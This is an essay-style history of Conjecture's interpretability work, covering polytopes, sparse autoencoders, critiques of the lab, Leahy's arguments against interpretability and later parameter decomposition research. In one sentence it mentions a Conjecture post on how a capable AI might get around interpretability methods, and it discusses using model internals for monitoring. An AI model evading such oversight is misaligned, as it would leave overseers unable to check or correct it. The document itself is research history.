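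Counting polytope boundaries takes little computation. Running the network once on each of two activations gives both spline codes, while the full derivative at the InceptionV1 layer described earlier is a matrix with 40,768 columns. Polytope density is best understood as a rough, easily computed estimate of how much the function changes, and using it this way doesn't require claiming that polytopes are the network's basic units.

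The polytope vocabulary can easily restate a fact without explaining it, as another exchange shows. A reader suggested that the infinite outermost polytopes might cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Sharkey thought some small changes might cross many boundaries and so send later activations in very different directions, but also called this "somewhat tautological", since a boundary is by definition where a neuron turns on or off.

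### The duck on a sunny day

The most damaging objection was about decomposition, which means breaking a network's activity into parts that can be understood separately and recombined. A commenter imagined taking a photo of a duck, adding a feature that means "this photo was taken on a sunny day", and getting a photo of a duck on a sunny day. If features are directions, this operation is roughly addition, but the commenter could not see what the equivalent would be for polytopes.

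Clusters need a separate feature for every combination. To represent 20 animals in ten kinds of weather, a network would need 200 clusters, whereas 30 directions would be enough, one for each animal and each kind of weather. Nothing in the cluster for "duck, sunny" would show what it shares with the cluster for "dog, sunny".

As a possible solution, the commenter suggested that sunny photos might share the same on-off states in a subset of neurons, and that setting those neurons to match could make the duck photo sunnier. But not every code belongs to a polytope, so changing some digits of the duck's code could produce one that describes no point.

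Sharkey agreed that this was a major question to answer before polytopes could be "really useful in mechanistic descriptions". The authors had chosen clustering to show that small regions have one meaning, and clustering would not split that meaning into parts. Sharkey suggested looking for directions among the spline codes themselves. Because a code records the path through several layers, such a direction would describe part of a path. If different directions involved different neurons, researchers could add them up. But Sharkey strongly expected them to share neurons, in which case addition would not always work. Sharkey did not yet know how to get around this.

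Black and colleagues had conceded much of this in the paper. Polytopes replace directions that are valid everywhere with ones that are valid only locally, and the paper offers no way to build a description from independent features. They wrote "we're not sure" whether the gains were worth these drawbacks. They added that the polytope lens might offer relatively little if networks mostly use linear representations.

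### Conjecture's test of progress

Conjecture published a harsher verdict on 23 November 2022, one day after the paper appeared on arXiv. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, reviewed the company's first eight months and wrote that "the current, practical utility of polytopes is negligible". Three of the retrospective's four authors, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, had also signed the polytope paper, but Sharkey did not sign the retrospective.

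They judged interpretability research by whether it produces new "affordances", meaning concrete things researchers can do differently after a breakthrough. The hand-built curve detectors in InceptionV1 would pass this test. The polytope paper didn't give researchers a new way to edit a network or predict its mistakes. Its best candidate for an affordance was the idea that dense boundaries mark where a direction stops being valid, which could have helped researchers anticipate when a model was about to behave unpredictably. The experiments only partly supported that idea.

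Leahy and colleagues did not rule out that polytopes would bring such affordances closer. They also thought the team had spent too long responding to feedback and polishing, and could have published sooner. They were just as severe about Conjecture's work in general. They were looking for results of the "woah, that really works" kind, and concluded that most of the company's work had made no meaningful progress on alignment.

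Two months after publication is early to apply such a test to a proposed basic unit, because the test measures usefulness and a correct description may need years of further work before it is useful. But the missing piece was already known in this case. Nobody could do much with polytopes without a decomposition, as Sharkey had told readers.

In the comments, Neel Nanda broadly agreed with the retrospective's main themes and did not think Conjecture had yet reached the hard core of alignment. Ben Pace appreciated that the company distinguished work it liked from progress on alignment, and rated its first months better than 87% of the outcomes he had expected. Alex Flint was more cautious about Conjecture's plan to work faster. Flint wrote that alignment research had been "a long slow slog" and that people who made real progress seemed to have stared at the problem for long periods.

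### The Omega critique

In June 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a critique of Conjecture, the second in its series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. Omega called most of Conjecture's public research low-quality and thought that all of it combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is shorter than a full conference paper and needs less novelty. It also raised concerns about the chief executive's trustworthiness, the company's rapid growth, its plan for balancing profit with safety and its response to criticism.

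Very little of Omega's critique is based on the polytope work. Omega chose three "representative" outputs that Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in 2022: the polytope post, the company's policy on keeping dangerous information secret, and *Simulators*, a post that describes language models as simulating the processes that produce text. Omega saw some merit in all three but thought their impact was limited. It considered two projects by Redwood Research, another safety lab, more novel and rigorous. One was causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour.

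Omega then assessed the polytope and simulator posts together. It wrote that both were exploratory, with "limited empirical evidence and unclear hypotheses", and that their evidence appeared to be cherry-picked. It also said the posts did not state how strongly their authors believed each hypothesis. Omega took its detailed example from *Simulators*. It did not criticise any specific polytope experiment or say which polytope results it thought were cherry-picked.

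Some of these charges fit the polytope paper better than others. "Limited empirical evidence" is fair, since two of the three predictions were tested only on InceptionV1 and the effect on boundary density was small. The charge of cherry-picking also has some merit, because the paper illustrated its clusters with examples and did not report what percentage of them had a single meaning. But the difference between image classes was statistically significant, the scaling experiments included an untrained network as a control, and the authors reported that their third prediction had partly failed. The charge of "unclear hypotheses" is hard to reconcile with the paper's three stated predictions, and the authors were open about their uncertainty.

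Omega also got two details wrong or nearly wrong. It called Sharkey "a contributor to the polytope lens post", although the paper lists Sharkey as an equal first author and Omega itself elsewhere called it "Sid and Lee's post". It also described the three outputs as accomplishments that Conjecture's retrospective had highlighted, but the retrospective had called the practical utility of polytopes negligible, a harsher judgment of the paper's usefulness than Omega's.

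Conjecture and Omega differed more over presentation. Conjecture thought it had put too much work into making its research legible, while Omega found many of the posts hard to understand and evaluate. Both can be right, because polishing a post does not always make its evidence easier to check.

Conjecture's executives called Omega's critique "a hit piece, whether intentional or not". They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly. They did not defend the polytope work. They complained that Omega ignored the company's current direction, judged it on outdated strategies and drew on confidential discussions with funders from August 2022. They declined to answer point by point unless Omega rewrote the critique. Omega replied that more than 90% of the critique came from public information and its own impressions, and that Conjecture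 had published little about its new direction. Omega softened the tone and removed some details, but kept its main conclusions.

### Judging high-risk research early

The best discussion of standards was in the comments on the critique, between Omega and two readers whom Omega identified in its replies as Marius and Rohin. Marius described Conjecture's approach as hits-based research, in which most projects fail and a few large successes justify the rest. Marius argued that criticising such a lab for its early output misses the point, because there is little to show until a project succeeds, and that it pushes researchers towards small, safe projects. Conjecture had labelled most of its posts as preliminary, so Marius thought it unfair to expect the quality of a conference paper.

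That defence fits the company's later posts better than the polytope paper. Marius described the paper as a big project that came before Conjecture switched to short research sprints, and Conjecture thought it had polished the paper too much.

Rohin asked how funders were supposed to make decisions if calling research hits-based protected it from criticism. Rohin said anyone who expected a future hit from Conjecture should give reasons. Omega agreed, and thought $10 million and a team of about twenty was a lot to commit to speculation. It said it would have valued rigorous negative results, which save other researchers from dead ends.

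Neither position is enough alone. If a strong team has a 20% chance of a hit with each project and a weak team has a 5% chance, the strong team will miss five times in a row about 33% of the time and the weak team about 77% of the time. Five straight misses therefore cut the odds that a team is strong by more than half, but strong teams have such runs often enough that other evidence about the team matters a great deal.

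Marius proposed looking at the research process, and took Conjecture's faster pace after its early disappointments as a good sign. Omega gave more weight to track record. It compared Conjecture with the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had produced well-known results before starting it. Omega wrote that it would still be more excited about Christiano's group, person for person, even if Conjecture copied the group's process entirely.

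Marius and Omega moved closer on several points. Marius agreed that Conjecture's output so far had not been that impressive, and Omega said it was glad that someone had written *Simulators*. Marius also reported that two short Conjecture projects had led independent researchers to change what they worked on. One project broke weight matrices into their main directions, and the other used sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders. Omega counted this in Conjecture's favour but insisted on including the cost of the failures. Marius at first called Omega's advice against working at Conjecture unjustified. After discussing with Rohin whether advice against joining an organisation needs stronger evidence than advice to join one, Marius objected mainly to the wording. Omega revised the advice and added a section on the team's track record.

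Marius did not include polytopes among Conjecture's valuable contributions. The paper also wasn't the kind of negative result that Omega said it would have welcomed, because it left open whether someone could decompose a network with polytopes.

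## Why Conjecture gave up interpretability research

Conjecture still planned to do interpretability research when it published its harsh retrospective in November 2022. Leahy and colleagues were drafting a new agenda that combined mechanistic interpretability with the study of language models, epistemology and research tools. They first replaced long projects like the polytope paper with much faster research cycles, and wrote that the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in its first six. They expected to publish several results within about a month.

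### The sprint posts

LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, an index of posts about the company, lists two of these results. Eric Winsor wrote about layer normalisation, the step that one reader had held against the polytope paper. Beren Millidge and Sid Black wrote about singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts:

**W** = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each part of the decomposition measures how far the input points along one direction, **v**, and writes the result along another direction, **u**, with strength σ. Millidge and Black called the decompositions of transformer weight matrices "highly interpretable" in the title of their post. But the **v** directions are always at right angles to each other, so there are too few of them to cover every feature in a network that uses superposition.

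Sparse autoencoders do not have this limit. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried them in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from mid-December 2022. Their autoencoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list of coefficients, **c** = ReLU(**Ex** + **b**), and rebuilds the vector as **Dc**. The columns of **D**, each of length 1, are the dictionary of directions. Training reduces the sum of the error in rebuilding **x** and a penalty on the coefficients. The penalty is proportional to c₁ + c₂ + … and pushes most coefficients to zero.

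They first tested the method on artificial data built from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each true feature, they found the most similar direction in the learned dictionary, and they averaged these similarities. Dictionaries between one and eight times the true size recovered the features almost completely, as long as the penalty fell within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten. This slightly surprised them, because an autoencoder can rebuild its input well from the wrong directions, and theirs did so when the penalty was too weak.

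They also found that larger dictionaries needed stronger penalties, which made the right settings harder to find. This happened at least partly because they had divided the penalty by the number of directions in the dictionary. If ten features are active at strength 1, the coefficients add up to 10 whatever the dictionary's size, so doubling the dictionary halves the penalty. Sharkey later called this choice "pretty silly" and credited Logan Smith with spotting the problem.

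The results on a real language model were much less clear. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the authors looked for indirect signs that they had found them. One sign was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since two dictionaries that have both found the true features should match. In a six-layer model trained on Wikipedia, they often didn't. Another sign was unused directions, which appeared in the artificial data once a dictionary had more directions than there were features to find. None appeared in the language model, even with the largest dictionaries. Taken at face value, this meant that a model with 256 dimensions held more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. The authors warned that, at that rate, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models. Sharkey came to regret publishing the number, which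 many people took too seriously, and strongly suspected that the language model autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge continued the work in January and February 2023 on a tiny model with 16 dimensions. In their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, they reported that a random sample of 31 directions included ones for Greek letters, for commas after numbers and for the 9 in dates such as 1945. They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so. They had not yet shown that the directions were more monosemantic than neurons or random directions.

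### What sparse autoencoders changed

"Polytope Lens" had noted that clustering is a dictionary with only one element active at a time. A sparse autoencoder answers the objection about the duck on a sunny day because it lets several elements be active at once, so it can describe the photo as some amount of the duck direction plus some amount of the sunny direction.

The drawback was a return to the view that Black and colleagues had wanted to amend. You can't tell from a dictionary of directions which later neurons will switch on when several features are active together, and that had been the paper's better argument for polytopes. Sharkey listed much the same gap when he reviewed the autoencoder report about a year later, writing that autoencoders do not provide a way to summarise how features interact.

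### Cognitive emulation and the departures

In early 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour published a proposal called cognitive emulation. They wanted to build bounded AI systems that reason in ways humans can follow, instead of systems that reach good answers through alien reasoning. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network after it has been trained, but Leahy and Alfour wanted to avoid building systems that need such an explanation.

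Anonymous critics of Conjecture wrote in June 2023 that many of its interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, had left after this change of direction. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a 2 June 2023 replication of the autoencoder experiments, describes Sharkey, Millidge and Braun as "formerly at Conjecture". The critics place the departures after the change, so the departures are unlikely to have caused it.

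The date of the change is less certain. Interpretability work probably tapered off over several months. The critics date the new agenda to November 2022, but that month Conjecture was still planning interpretability work and was about to publish more. On 30 April 2023, the three authors posted their slides as *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*. They explained that they had not had much time for the project since December, but they still hoped to apply the method to larger models.

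Conjecture does not appear to have announced the end of its interpretability programme at the time, or given a reason for it. Its public statements support three possible explanations to different degrees.

### Results, money and strategy

Disappointing results are the most obvious possible reason. Conjecture had judged polytopes to be of negligible practical use, and the autoencoder report ended with the question of whether the project was worth continuing. Its authors worried that the research might never be useful for the most advanced models, and were increasingly attracted to building models without superposition instead.

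However, the retrospective was about as critical of Conjecture's other research, so it doesn't explain why Conjecture gave up interpretability in particular. Leahy and colleagues were also more hopeful about the interpretability team in November than before. The autoencoder researchers thought they could solve the remaining problems without a major research effort.

The evidence about money is more direct. Leahy and colleagues wrote that they would have preferred to pursue more lines of research, but that limited funding made it sensible to concentrate on one unifying agenda. They said alignment funding had been heavily constrained even before "recent events", presumably the collapse that month of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had invested in Conjecture. Raising money from the usual alignment funders had taken them much longer than expected. They now thought they should have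 built products earlier and looked more to venture capital, and they were setting up a separately branded product arm, Lemma Labs. The critics reported that Conjecture had tried to raise another round from investors aligned with effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, and had largely failed. They estimated that by mid-2023 about a third of the staff worked on products, such as the transcription service Verbalize.

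A shortage of money explains why Conjecture narrowed its research, but not why it kept cognitive emulation and dropped interpretability. The November plan for a single agenda still included interpretability, and Leahy and colleagues said product work would not take resources from research. Cognitive emulation also wasn't obviously cheaper, since it meant designing a new kind of AI system, while the autoencoder team had been working with very small models.

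The remaining explanation is a change in strategic view. In November 2022, Leahy and colleagues had urged other organisations to publish short interpretability experiments often, even if unpolished, except where they contained dangerous information. Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, strongly agreed in the comments. Four months later, Leahy gave a talk at MIT arguing that interpretability would by default probably do more harm than good. He posted the slides with a short written summary in August 2023.

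The talk shows that the chief executive had turned against most work of this kind by March 2023. But the talk came after the cognitive emulation proposal, and its written summary covers the field as a whole without mentioning Conjecture's own programme. The talk may describe the reason for the change or a conclusion that Leahy reached afterwards. The evidence shows at most that Conjecture had to choose for financial reasons, and that its leaders' opinion of interpretability fell at around the same time.

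### Leahy's first argument: thinking outside the network

Leahy's first argument was that an advanced AI system will do much of its thinking outside its own network. It will learn as it goes, interact with its surroundings and store large parts of its reasoning there. Predicting what it will do therefore requires a model of those surroundings as well as of the network. Leahy added that such a system will reflect on its own thinking, so one would also need a theory of how it thinks and learns.

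Suppose an AI agent keeps a file of plans and consults it before each step. A perfect account of the network might show that it reads the file and follows the plans, but it would not show what the plans will be next week, after the agent has read its email and edited the file.

One commenter objected that a language model's environment is just text, and that other systems' environment is their training data. Leahy answered that his argument was mainly about more general systems. Another commenter expected advanced AI to do its thinking internally, because moving data in and out is slow and a system could improve itself more efficiently by changing its own code. Leahy strongly disagreed, but accepted that this was a crux and that he might be wrong. A third commenter agreed with Leahy and added that existing AI systems could already write and call their own software, and call systems that other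 companies control.

Leahy was right on this point, since AI agents now routinely write notes, run code and call other programs. But this makes interpretability insufficient rather than useless, because someone still has to know how the network will respond to its input and whether its output matches what it represents internally as true. Moving reasoning outside the network can also make oversight easier, because a person can read a file of plans far more readily than a vector of activations. The argument applies equally to any other method that studies a model in isolation, including most safety tests.

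Conjecture had raised similar doubts before. In 2022 it published a post on how a capable AI might get around interpretability methods even if the research went well, but it kept working on interpretability.

### Leahy's second argument: who uses the findings

The second argument was political. Leahy expected most interpretability findings to make AI systems more capable rather than easier to oversee, because institutions have strong incentives to use any gain in capability and few to submit to monitoring and control. He called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early science, and thought that, for the moment, it did more to make AI companies look safe than to reduce the risk of extinction.

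Leahy conceded that much of this came from a lack of coordination between AI developers and from the drawbacks of publishing in such an adversarial setting. If so, the problem is who gets the findings, and researchers could share them more selectively. One commenter suggested a screened network of safety-focused companies, groups and independent researchers, but noted that companies working on capabilities might hire its members. Conjecture already had a binding internal policy on dangerous information, so it could have kept an interpretability team and published less. Leahy's argument is therefore stronger against open publication than against doing the research.

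The history of the autoencoder report gives Leahy some support. Two teams took up the method in 2023. One was at Anthropic, the company Leahy had singled out, and trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 256 times that many features. Sharkey supervised the other project, which found features that were on average more interpretable than neurons. He considered all this a success, though Leahy could accept the same facts and disagree. Sharkey guessed that the report had saved Anthropic's line of research between 0.1 and 4 months, and thought it partly vindicated Conjecture's policy of publishing quick, rough results.

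But the first half of Leahy's prediction is right only if the ideas both reach a large AI company and make models more capable. The best-known uses of sparse autoencoders have been in interpretability research.

### Sparse autoencoders lose favour

By 2025 sparse autoencoders were popular enough that researchers were paying attention to their limits. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), which cites the Conjecture report among the method's sources, applied them to networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned nothing, so interpretable features found in one cannot be evidence of what training produced. Black and colleagues had used untrained networks as a control for the same reason.

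In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Autoencoder features did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers based on a single direction in a model's activations. Because probes also use a model's internals, the result counts against autoencoders but not against reading internals in general. The experiment is also slight evidence against Leahy's second argument, since it shows one of the largest AI developers testing interpretability methods as a way to monitor its models.

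Sharkey had already described several faults in the method. The features were probably too fine-grained, and they did not necessarily match the distinctions the network used. The penalty on coefficients also makes them too small. A reader showed this with a one-feature autoencoder reconstructing the number 2. If the loss for an output *x* is (2 − *x*)² + *x*, it is lowest at *x* = 1.5.

### From activations to parameters

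After leaving Conjecture, Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and later moved to the interpretability company Goodfire. In the AXRP podcast episode *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), interviewer Daniel Filan introduced him as best known for early work on sparse autoencoders.

By then Sharkey and Braun were studying networks' parameters, the weights and biases learned in training, instead of their activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting a network's parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original parameters, with as few pieces as possible needed for any one input.

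For example, the first weight matrix of the two-neuron network from earlier has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first piece can hold the first row and the second piece the second row, with zeros elsewhere. For the input (0.4, 0.2), removing the first piece leaves h₁ with only its bias of −1, so h₁ stays off and the output does not change. Removing the second piece lowers h₂ from 0.2 to 0, which changes the output. The spline code for this input is therefore 01, because only the second piece is needed.

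In this small network, the list of needed pieces matches the spline code in every region. In a larger network, one piece can involve many neurons, so a short list of pieces might replace a code with thousands of digits. This resembles the grouping of polytopes that Black and colleagues wanted, although the new method doesn't calculate polytopes. The method also addresses their complaint that a list of features leaves out the computation. As Goodfire notes in a summary of its later work, reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

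The first version took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a method that randomly removes pieces an input supposedly doesn't need, and trains the decomposition so that the output stays about the same. This version could handle slightly larger models and recovered the known mechanisms of toy models better. It also avoided the shrinkage of learned parameters, which is similar to a fault in sparse autoencoders.

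In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Goodfire's researchers applied the method to a small but complete language model. They decomposed its attention layers, which sparse autoencoders had worked poorly on and Black and colleagues had left as an open problem for polytopes. The pieces had specific, interpretable roles and typically spanned several attention heads, the parallel units in an attention layer. The researchers also traced how the model closes brackets and edited its parameters by hand to change how it worked.

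Hand editing is close to the "affordance" that Conjecture had wanted from interpretability in 2022. It could also support either side of Leahy's second argument, because it might remove a dangerous behaviour or improve a useful one. In their post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Its usefulness for oversight remains a prediction until someone tries it on such a model.

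### Conjecture in 2026

Conjecture continued for about three years after its interpretability programme ended. It set out a roadmap for "2025 and beyond", but in March 2026 Leahy announced that the project was ending. He stepped down as chief executive and became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence.
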